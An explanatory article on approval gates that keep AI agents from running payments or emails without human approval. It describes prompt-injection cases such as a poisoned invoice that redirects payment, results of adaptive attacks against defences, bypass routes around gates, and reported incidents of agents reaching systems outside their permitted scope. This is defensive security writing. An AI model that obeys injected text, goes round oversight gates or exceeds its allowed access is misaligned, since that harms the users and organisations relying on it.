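# Approval gates for AI agents: what a subverted planner cannot do, and where the guarantee ends

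## AI agents, planners and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. People use agents to sort email, book appointments, query databases and write software. An approval gate is code that holds back certain actions until a person or other authorised reviewer approves them. Developers build gates because a stranger who can get text to the model, for instance by sending an email, can sometimes change which actions it chooses.

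### The agent loop

An agent's planner is the language model that decides which action to take next. It can only output text, so developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments. To use a tool, the planner outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The tool call is only a proposal until something executes it. In a simple agent, code outside the model reads the proposal, immediately runs the matching function and adds the result to the planner's next input.

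Suppose a student asks an agent to book a chemistry lesson. On the first pass, the planner's input, known as its context, contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the student's request and the list of tools. The planner outputs a call to search for tutors. Code runs the search and appends the results to the context. On the second pass, the planner processes the whole context again, now including the search results, and outputs a call to book one of the tutors. Code runs that call and appends a confirmation. On the third pass, no work remains, so the planner outputs a message with the time of the lesson and the loop stops.

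Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe this way of working as a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. They find its security weakness in the observations, because every result that comes back can influence the next decision. This also makes the design useful, since an agent that could not react to a failed search or a full calendar would get little done.

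### Prompt injection

*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, writes the context as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the data: retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker, who need not be a user of the agent, puts some text *x* into one of the data segments. The model treats *x* as an instruction, and its response violates the intent of *s* or *u*.

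*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. An agent that also has health-tracking tools books a tutoring session. Someone has added an instruction to the text that the booking tool returns. Instead of reporting the booking, the planner then outputs a call that logs a blood pressure of 118 over 76 and a resting heart rate of 64. The user didn't ask for this, but the call has the same format as one that serves the request.

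Prompt injection works because the planner receives instructions and data through the same channel. A database can accept a command and its values through separate inputs, so it does not execute a value that looks like a command. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Markers in the sequence show where the system prompt ends and a web page begins, and developers train models to give the parts different authority. Trained models tend to respect that difference, but no mechanism enforces it. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, call the problem structural for this reason, and cite work by Zverev and colleagues in which models did poorly on a formal measure of how well they separate instructions from data.

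Developers also cannot solve prompt injection by training a planner to ignore every instruction it finds in data, because some tasks require following those instructions. A coding agent that installs a project has to follow the installation notes in the project's files, and an email assistant has to act on a colleague's request to move a meeting. Which instructions the agent should follow depends on what the user wanted, and in the basic loop the planner is the only component that judges this.

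### Defences that rely on a model's judgement

Many defences try to make the planner resist attacks, or add a second model to spot them. Developers often tested these defences against a static set of attacks, which is a fixed list of known hostile texts. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, studies the defence, tries an attack, looks at the outcome and tries again.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and published the work at USENIX Security in 2026. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two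 of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
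| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate detector model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret check that the attacker does not know | MELON | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

This did not show up in static tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of the attacks in a standard static set, and MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

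The percentages are not comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's own benchmark. Some of the attackers also had a lot of help. Those facing the detectors, for example, saw the detector's confidence score after each try, which few real attackers would. Still, Zhan, Fang and colleagues independently reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing all eight of the agent defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

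The detectors failed even though they are separate from the planner. They are also neural networks, and an attacker can search for text that misleads both the detector and the planner. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

### Results for the models of 2026

Models have improved since those experiments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test with human attackers, a competition run with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message to the user also showed no sign of it. In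 one scenario, a fake marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user sees a normal-looking list of urgent mail.

Participants in the competition could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which makes the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a per-attempt rate understates the risk from repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card (the developer's published test report) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least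 one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which for *p* = 17.8% passes 99% at the 24th attempt. The measured figure is lower, so the attempts are not independent, and some cases evidently resist repeated attempts.

Later models did better on their developers' tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the prompt injection results from Anthropic's July 2026 safety evaluation of Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The same article notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In August 2026, OpenAI reported success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks by an automated attacker and 3.77% for indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's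 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind got far worse results in November 2026. They built 100 scenarios like the tutoring one, in which the attacker's goal is a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, and allowed an AI attacker up to 320 tries at each. Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, the best defender was Argon itself, which resisted the attacks in 66% of scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted them in 10%, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 1% each.

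Two features of the set-up lower these numbers. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and the goals were harmless, so whatever a model had learned about refusing dangerous actions did not help it. A smaller test kept Google's protections on and used openly malicious goals, a weaker attacker and a limit of only 25 queries. In that test, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

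Comparing attackers may be more informative than any single score. With 150 tries per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three less capable Gemini models, but its resistance fell to 87% when the attacker was Argon itself. Tests using only the weaker attackers would have shown perfect robustness. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many models, reports that an average of 19.6% of attack runs were compromised, according to an AI judge. These results depend on the attacker, the number of tries and the setting at least as much as on the model under attack.

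### Why designers assume a subverted planner

Such rates are of little use to someone deciding whether an agent may make payments. An attacker chooses the text, the timing and the number of attempts, so a benchmark average gives no upper bound on the attacker's success rate. Testing cannot establish one either, because an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken, as Nasr and colleagues point out. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) conclude that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

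Security designers assume the extreme case, a subverted planner that always outputs whatever the attacker wants. Aljumaily and colleagues include this case among the attackers they study, as a fully compromised model that follows the attacker's instructions with probability 1.

Designers assume a subverted planner so that the security argument doesn't depend on the planner's failure rate, which nobody can bound. A protection that holds under this assumption also holds against future attackers and other causes of bad output, such as a poisoned model file, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list among the risks from an agent's suppliers. The assumption doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. Claude Opus 5 resisted every browser attack in Anthropic's test, and real attackers usually know less about their target than competition participants do. For an agent that can only do small and reversible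 things, an attack success rate of 2% may be tolerable, and a developer might reasonably spend no effort on stronger protection.

### What computer security had already worked out

Operating system designers faced a similar problem half a century ago, when they had to run untrusted programs on machines that many people shared. Aljumaily and colleagues trace their approach to that work.

James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a component that checks a program's attempts to use resources against a record of what that program may do. Anderson required that programs be unable to tamper with the monitor, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. An approval gate is a reference monitor for tool calls. The last requirement rules out a large language model as the monitor, since nobody can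 yet analyse one completely.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for protection in 1975, and several apply to agents with little change. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. For an agent, this means that every route to an effect must pass through the gate. A gate on the email tool achieves little if the planner can also send mail through an unguarded command line. Least privilege gives each component only the permissions required for its job. Del Rosario and colleagues apply it to an agent that first adds up a cost and then emails the total. While the agent is calculating, it should have access to the calculator but not to email. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless there is a positive reason to grant it, so a tool that no one has yet classified would wait for approval.

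Norm Hardy's 1988 paper on the confused deputy explains why ordinary permission checks do not stop prompt injection. Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request. Similarly, the sender of a malicious email has no access to the recipient's files, but the agent that processes the email does. If a permission check only verifies who is making the request, the request passes because the agent's credentials are valid. A gate therefore has to examine the particular action and whether anyone with authority wanted it.

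An agent's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights (its learned parameters) and system prompt, even though their survey treats the model's output as untrusted code. Aljumaily and colleagues leave the model out. Their trusted base consists of the monitor, its policy, the tool implementations, the channel that carries approvals, and a taint tracker, which labels data by its source.

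Approval gates depend on keeping the model out of the decision to run an action. The planner proposes actions but holds no credentials. The gate, which is ordinary code outside the model, allows each proposal, holds it for approval or blocks it. An executor that holds the credentials then carries out what the gate allows. Training the planner to resist injection is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of bad proposals, but the claim that a subverted planner cannot run a gated action by itself does not rely on that training.

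## What the guarantee says and what it assumes

An approval gate supports the single claim that if a gated action runs, an authorised reviewer approved it first. Stating this exactly is easier if we separate three events that people tend to merge when they say an agent "sent" an email.

### Proposal, admission and effect

In *CONTINUITY*, a paper on combining security controls for agents, Zheng and Yang (2026) distinguish a proposal, an admission and an effect. An admission is a security control's authorisation of the planner's proposal. An effect is the resulting change in the outside world, such as money arriving in an account.

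A prompt injection can fully subvert the planner and still cause no effect if the gate refuses the resulting proposal. A harmless proposal can also cause a harmful effect if some component changes its arguments after the gate admits it. Zheng and Yang therefore count only harmful effects, and assume in every test that the attacker already controls the planner.

Time can also pass between these events. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, considers company agents that work for hours from a snapshot of policies and facts. By the time such an agent proposes a payment, someone may have cancelled the order. In Salas's design, agents may work from old information, but a central service checks each proposal against the current state before it takes effect. An approval likewise has to still be valid when the action runs.

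### The formal statement

Let *G* be the set of gated actions. An action includes its arguments, so paying £100 and paying £200 to the same account are different actions. The guarantee is:

> For every planner *P*, every run of the system with *P*, every action *a* in *G* and every time *t*, if *a* executes at *t*, then someone issued an approval for *a* before *t*, the approval was still valid at *t*, and no earlier execution had used it.

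An approval is valid if it came from an authorised reviewer, has not expired and still stands. An execution spends the approval that it uses. Since every execution needs its own approval, it follows that

executions of *a* up to time *t* ≤ approvals issued for *a* before time *t*.

If the reviewers approve nothing, the right-hand side is zero and no gated action runs, whatever the planner outputs.

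The guarantee covers "every planner", including a well-behaved model, a model that makes random mistakes and a subverted planner. It doesn't depend on the planner's accuracy or training, so it still holds if developers replace the model with a better or worse one. By contrast, they have to measure an attack success rate again after each model update.

A more capable planner can still cause trouble by making one of the guarantee's assumptions false. It might find a bug in the gate that a weaker planner would miss, or write a more persuasive explanation for the reviewer. The guarantee is conditional, so it remains true in these cases but no longer applies. A developer who switches to a stronger model doesn't need a new proof, but should check the assumptions again.

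Software can check a guarantee of this form on a simplified model of an agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest treating the language model's outputs as nondeterministic choices. The software then tries every output the planner could produce, however unlikely, to find a run that breaks a rule such as "no external email without approval". They warn that the number of states to explore grows very quickly on long tasks.

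### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is short and uses three facts about the system:

1. The planner's output is data. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a design for checking tool calls, the host program intercepts each call and treats it as untrusted data. An injected note may get the planner to claim that the customer has already approved a refund. The claim achieves nothing, because the host looks for approvals in its own records.
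2. Only the executor can act. OpenParallax, an agent product, runs the language model in one process and the tools in another. According to its documentation, even a fully compromised agent process can only send proposals.
3. The executor runs a gated action only if the gate releases it. The gate does so only after it finds a valid, unspent approval for that action and marks the approval as spent.

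If a gated action *a* executes, the executor must have run it, because nothing else can. The gate must therefore have released *a*, which means it found a valid, unspent approval for *a*. This argument doesn't depend on why the planner proposed *a*, so it holds for every planner.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, prove a close equivalent of this guarantee, including single use. Their monitor keeps a set Π of issued approvals and a set *U* of spent ones, both initially empty. A gated call needs a matching approval that is in Π but not in *U*. When the monitor allows the call, it adds that approval to *U* before the tool runs, and no later step removes it. By induction, each approval leads to at most one execution.

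In *Agenra*, the monitor marks an approval as spent before making the payment. A failed call therefore still spends its approval, and the user may have to approve the same payment again. If the monitor marked the approval as spent only after the payment went through, and the connection failed halfway, it couldn't determine whether the money had moved, and a retry might pay twice.

Other groups have proved related results. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) uses a function that allows or denies an action based on the action, its parameters and the context. If the function is deterministic, involves no language model and checks every action, no sequence of model outputs can make a denied action run. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to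 check 53 statements about their own approval system and several weaker designs. Their system's main properties held for an unlimited number of sessions, and Tamarin found the expected attacks on the weaker designs.

None of these proofs is deep, and their main value is probably the assumptions each one lists. The proofs are about models of systems, and the running code may differ from those models. Zheng and Yang have not proved that their Python program matches their model. Shivakumar and colleagues run some of the proved functions in their monitor but still have to trust the Python code around them. A bug in that code could let an unapproved action through without contradicting the theorem.

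### An invoice assistant

A small company, for example, might use an AI assistant to handle incoming invoices. The assistant can read invoices and past correspondence, fetch web pages and write notes to a file without approval. Sending an email or making a payment is gated, so the office manager must approve each one.

On an ordinary day, a printing firm sends an invoice for £1,840. The planner reads it, looks up the firm's website, writes a note and proposes paying that amount to the firm's account. The gate holds the proposal until the manager has checked the amount and the account and approved the payment. The executor then makes the payment. Next, the planner proposes a confirmation email, which also needs the manager's approval.

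Now suppose that an attacker sends an invoice containing text that completely subverts the planner. Without any approval, the planner can:

- read every invoice and message that its reading tool can open
- fetch any web page, possibly leaking data through the address it requests
- write false notes that staff or the assistant may later rely on
- propose any payment or email, as often as the attacker likes and with any explanation
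- skip genuine invoices, or report a payment that never happened

If the guarantee holds, the planner cannot:

- make a payment or send an email that the manager has not approved
- use the approval for the printing firm's payment to pay a different account
- use one approval to pay the printing firm twice
- approve its own proposals

The attacker can do a lot of damage with the actions on the first list. Zheng and Yang list several of the same problems as attacks that remain possible in their system, including floods of rejected proposals and harmful text that never reaches a protected tool. But the attacker can't get money without the manager's approval. The planner might propose paying the £1,840 to the attacker's account and claim that the printing firm has changed banks. If the manager believes this and approves the payment, the attacker gets the money, and the guarantee has still held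 because an approval existed.

### The five assumptions

The guarantee is only useful if five assumptions hold.

1. Every route is mediated, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. This would fail for the invoice assistant if the company's bank also accepted payment orders through a web address that the fetching tool could open. Zheng and Yang prove that a single reachable bypass is enough to defeat the guarantee for that kind of effect. Salas ran a small test in which the central service issued 18 commands and exactly 18 effects occurred. With direct credentials that bypassed the service, eight more effects occurred. A separate comparison of records detected all eight, but only afterwards. Mediation therefore also requires keeping the executor's credentials away from the planner.

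2. Someone has sorted the actions correctly. Here the action does go through the gate, but the gate lets it run because it has the wrong label. If the notes file sat in a folder that another program automatically emailed to clients, writing a note would amount to sending an email. The formal statement would remain true, since note-writing isn't in *G*, but it would no longer protect what the company cares about. Tools that only read can have the same problem. Salas points out that a nominally read-only call is itself an effect if it sends confidential data outside the organisation, because nobody can take the data back.

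3. The attacker cannot forge approvals. If the manager approved payments by typing "yes" in a chat where the planner could also post under the manager's name, the planner could approve its own proposals. Formal proofs usually take this assumption for granted. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) includes 139 theorems checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and they establish that each approval works only once. Whether the issuer is honest, and whether the approval service keeps its records correctly, remain hypotheses.

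4. An approval covers exactly what runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who approves a reply to an email. If her approval permits the next use of the sending tool with any arguments, an injected call can use it to send her private data. Her own reply then never goes out, because the injected call has spent the approval. If she approves the exact arguments, the injected call can run only if it sends the very reply that she approved.

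5. The approver judges well. The manager notices that the printing firm's account number has changed and phones the firm before approving. Shivakumar and colleagues say explicitly that their monitor checks that an approval exists and that the call consumes it, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

Mediation, sorting, unforgeable approvals and exact coverage together determine whether the agent can make a payment or send an email without approval. They concern code and configuration, so engineers can inspect them, test them and sometimes prove that they hold. The approver's judgement determines whether approval provides any protection. If a manager approves everything without looking, the formal statement still holds, but the company is about as safe as it would be with no gate.

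Kodathala and colleagues show this difference by removing one of their hypotheses, that people decide from the gate's trusted description of an action and ignore the agent's own explanation. Without it, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the person believes the explanation and approves. The person's device had still signed the exact payment that ran, but the claim that the person knowingly approved it no longer held. Even when the gate describes a harmful action accurately, people can still approve it.

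Replacing the person with a fixed rule doesn't remove this limit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, notes that a change that passes a sound automated check satisfies only the policies written into the check, and can still be wrong if the evidence was out of date. Bhattarai and Vu accept a similar limit in their system, where a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email.

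### Safety and liveness

The gate's guarantee is what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning that some bad event never happens. Here, the bad event is an unapproved payment. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the assistant will ever pay a genuine invoice. That would require a liveness property, meaning that some good event eventually happens.

Let σ be a run and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. A set Γ of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run σ outside Γ, there is some *i* such that every run beginning with σ[..*i*] is also outside Γ. Each violation therefore happens at a definite step, and nothing later can undo it. For the gate, that is the step at which a gated action executes without a valid, unspent approval.

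In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has access only to the steps so far in a single run, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on what happens later or on what would have happened in a different run.

Access control, which restricts who may do what, is a safety property, but a ban on leaking information is not. Suppose the invoice assistant fetches a web page whose address ends in 1840. This reveals the amount of the printing firm's invoice only if the planner would have fetched a different address for a different amount, which the monitor cannot determine from one run. The monitor can prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on fetching any page after reading an invoice, but this would also block many harmless requests.

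Schneider's example of a promise that a monitor cannot enforce is a seller's promise to deliver a service that a customer has paid for. After payment, a monitor can block every action by the seller except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this analysis to agents whose actions are irreversible. Ray requires a gate to be both sound, meaning that no violation gets through, and transparent, meaning that the gate never blocks or changes anything in a run that follows the policy. Given a fixed set of reliable yes-or-no checks, a deterministic gate can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties that its memory can track (leaving aside a policy that no run satisfies). A daily limit on payments to each recipient is one such property. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation"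 is not, because the gate must allow or block the payment before the confirmation could arrive. Allowing it risks a violation, and blocking it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Ray doesn't prove a separate theorem for gates that refer decisions to people, but the approval rule requires little memory, since the gate only has to record which approvals exist and which have been used.

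A deadline such as "No approved invoice waits more than three days" is technically a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment. But Schneider shows that a monitor can't enforce a rule of this kind, because stopping the program doesn't keep the deadline from passing.

A gate can therefore satisfy its guarantee by refusing everything. Schneider describes a policy that permits no runs as the limiting case of making a policy stricter. To catch this problem, Shivakumar and colleagues' analysis tool searches separately for forbidden actions and for useful results. If it finds neither, it labels the policy "vacuous" instead of "safe".

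Loosening a policy doesn't necessarily make an agent more useful, either. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that should delete files A and B once each. The monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits. The list contains one permission to delete B, followed by one to delete A, and the agent can delete A and then B. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission and leaves only the one for A. The agent can then delete A a second time, which the policy should forbid, but can no longer delete B, which the task requires.

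Even a gate that blocks only the right actions doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which tested gates on airline customer service tasks, notes that an agent may fail to recover after a gate blocks a forbidden action. If the approval service goes down, Salas's design stops all effects until it returns. Backup servers shorten the wait but don't change what the service may allow. The quality of the invoice assistant's planner therefore still strongly affects whether the printing firm is paid on time, even though it doesn't affect whether an unapproved payment can run.

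## Building a gate that the planner cannot go round

Of the guarantee's five assumptions, complete mediation depends most on how engineers build the agent. They usually start with a propose-commit split, in which the planner can draft an action but other code decides whether to carry it out. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* sorts an agent's tools on this basis. Read tools retrieve information, propose tools produce drafts, such as a new router configuration, and execute tools change the live system. According to Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, the survey treats "excessive agency", a common term for an agent having more power than it needs, as mostly a failure to make this split cleanly.

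### One payment, step by step

Suppose the invoice assistant proposes paying the printing firm £1,840.

The proposal starts as a typed request to a payment tool, with separate fields for the recipient, amount, currency and invoice number. The gate can reject a request with a missing field, and the effect of a valid request is clear because the payment tool does only one thing. If the planner used a shell, a program that runs any command it is given, the gate would have to determine the effect from the command's text. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that rules restricting a command's arguments are fragile because the same command can be written in many ways. The survey's design therefore provides a restricted interface for each privileged task and no general shell by default.

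Next, code converts the request to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing each action. "£1,840" and "1840.00" become the same value, and the firm's nickname in the address book becomes an account number. Zheng and Yang's program puts the fields in a fixed order, allows only whole numbers and computes a short digital fingerprint of the result. Without a canonical form, the gate might check one reading of the request while the executor acts on another. Symbolic links cause the same problem because they are file names that lead to other files. In Claude Code, permission to read a file applies only if both the link and the file it leads to match the rule, whereas a ban applies if either matches.

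The gate then applies its policy and either runs the request, refuses it or holds it for approval. The company might set the gate to refuse every payment above £10,000. Without a policy check, the office manager would have to consider every proposal, including ones that nobody in the company has the authority to approve.

This payment is below the limit, so the gate puts it in a queue that the planner cannot edit. If the gate kept no copy and relied on the planner to resubmit the payment after approval, a subverted planner could submit a different one. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a separate transaction manager that locks the approved content, so other components can read it but not change it.

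The manager checks the amount and account on a screen that the gate controls, and approves the payment. The gate records the decision so that the executor has something to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" is not enough, because it doesn't identify what she approved or which version of the policy applied.

The executor is a separate process, and only it holds the company's bank credentials. It compares the record with the pending payment and sends the order to the bank. If the planner's process also held the credentials, a subverted planner could skip the earlier steps and contact the bank directly.

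Finally, the system logs the proposal, the decision and the bank's response. A missing log wouldn't let an unapproved payment through, but the company would struggle to investigate fraud or notice payments that had bypassed the gate. The approval record also helps if the connection fails halfway through a payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a unique key from the record and send it with every attempt, so that the receiving service can recognise a retry, provided it supports such keys.

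Zheng and Yang removed checks from their own program one at a time to measure what each contributed. They used 128 test cases, covering 32 kinds of fault in each of four areas (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents).

| Check removed | Cases in which a harmful effect became possible |
|---|---|
| Mediation of every route | 24 |
| Protection against reusing a permit | 8 |
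| Match between the permit and the exact action | 4 |
| Check on who is presenting the permit | 4 |
| Last-minute check for withdrawn permission | 4 |
| Rule against widening an agent's authority | 0 |

The last row is zero because other checks caught the same faults. Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, designed the faults themselves, so the counts show which faults each check catches but not how common they are.

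The checks add little delay. The full sequence took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding the network, the language model and permanent storage. The core of the program is 1,523 lines long, short enough for a person to read in full, in keeping with Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

### The gate function

The survey of network operations agents defines the gate's decision as a function of a proposed action *a*, the evidence *E* behind it and the policy Π:

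> *g*(*a*, *E*, Π) = 1 if Π(*a*) = 1, *I*(*x* ⊕ *a*) = 1 and Integrity(*E*) = 1; otherwise *g*(*a*, *E*, Π) = 0.

Here, *x* is the current state of the network, and *x* ⊕ *a* is its state after the action. The function *I* checks the invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. The gate lets the action run only if *g* = 1.

For example, an agent might propose opening a path through a firewall because the logs suggest that a payroll server has lost contact with its database. The policy check determines whether this agent may change this firewall. The invariant check works out how the change would affect the network, and fails if visitors on the office wi-fi could then reach the payroll server. The integrity check examines where the logs came from and whether they agree with other measurements.

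All three checks are necessary because they catch different problems. If an attacker has forged the logs, the agent may propose a change that the policy permits and that breaks no invariant, but that nobody needs. To detect forged evidence, the survey suggests comparing several kinds of measurement. If the measurements disagree by more than a threshold set in advance using clean data, the system should seek confirmation or give the agent less autonomy. But several sensors can be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them doesn't prove they are right.

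The gate guarantees only what these three checks cover, and only if the checks are sound. Even a perfect check of which machines can reach each other does not show whether the new path will be overloaded. The checking program may also have a bug, or the firewall may fail to apply the change correctly.

The formula has no term for human approval, although the survey lists approvals among the gates a change may have to pass. An approval gate in effect adds a fourth condition, that a valid approval for *a* exists. The survey presents the framework around this function as a design template, and most of its components have not been tested together in a working agent that can change a live network.

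### When the gate cannot decide

Under default deny, Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, a gate blocks any action that no rule permits. A gate that fails closed also blocks an action whenever it can't complete a check, for example because the check crashed. Without these two properties, an attacker could get past the gate by sending a request that its rules don't cover or by overloading it until a check fails.

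A gate can block an action without rejecting it for good. Zheng and Yang's program refuses a request with an invalid signature, but if a request only lacks evidence, the program refers it to a person. For example, an invoice amount that nobody has verified may still be genuine. In their tests, the program referred all 200 requests that only lacked evidence and ran none of them.

Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a shell command, and always asks if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. It also treats file rules with unusable patterns cautiously. A rule that grants access then approves nothing, while a rule that denies access still protects the exact path written in it.

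A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, around what a program can read, change or connect to. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, in May 2026, if Claude Code's sandbox could not start, perhaps because a software package was missing, Claude Code by default displayed a warning and ran commands without it. Administrators could change a setting to make the sandbox fail closed, so that commands would not run if it could not start. The default let people keep working on unsupported computers, but an organisation that relied on the sandbox as a security gate needed to change it.

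### Keeping credentials in the executor

Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that before agents, the person who approved a change to a software project on GitHub typically also held the login token that authorised it. With an agent, a person may review the change in one program while the agent's process holds the token in another, so the agent can merge the change before the person has approved it.

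Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with credential confinement, in which only the executor, which they call a commit adapter, holds the credential. As evidence that the design is practical, they reconstructed approval records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. They have not tested the design in a live approval system, and they leave open how a particular agent should enforce the confinement.

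This is a serious gap for coding agents on a personal computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor typically run shell commands that can access the user's credentials. A subverted planner could use those credentials to bypass even a well-designed adapter and make changes directly.

When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in the cloud, the system makes some secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The planner therefore can't use a secret that was only needed to install a private software package. If a task needs a credential after setup, as a payment does, a separate executor still has to hold it.

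### Several routes to the same effect

Zheng and Yang call two actions effect-equivalent if they have the same effects in the outside world:

> *a* ≡ₑ *a*′ if and only if Effects(*a*) = Effects(*a*′).

An agent can send a customer list to an outsider by email, web request, browser form, shell command or a message to another agent, so a gate on the email tool alone leaves four routes open. Anthropic warns that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool doesn't prevent network access if the agent can still run shell commands. A Claude Code rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself.

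Zheng and Yang recommend starting from the effects that need protection and finding every interface that can produce each one, including alternative names for a tool, direct use of a software library and procedures that run after a crash. Tests should then check whether the effect is reachable, not just whether every registered tool has a rule. Finding every route is hard, and their program doesn't find equivalent routes automatically. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents reached systems outside their permitted scope, which is evidence that even leading developers leave some routes unguarded.

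Payments are easier to contain than data leaks. A payment from the company's account normally requires a bank credential, so keeping that credential in the executor prevents the planner from making a payment by any other route. Sending out a customer list requires only a connection to the outside world, so engineers have to control the connection itself, usually by running the agent in a sandbox whose network traffic all passes through one checkpoint.

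Network control also depends on file control. Anthropic explains that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out private login keys, and without file isolation, it could tamper with the system to regain network access. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system applies both restrictions to each shell command and any program it starts, so the gate doesn't have to recognise every way of writing a command that opens a connection.

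### Prompts and the gate's own settings

A system prompt instruction such as "always ask before sending an email" may make an ordinary planner behave better, but it isn't a gate, because a subverted planner ignores it. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt or in the project's instruction file influence what the model tries to do in Claude Code, while the surrounding program enforces the permission rules.

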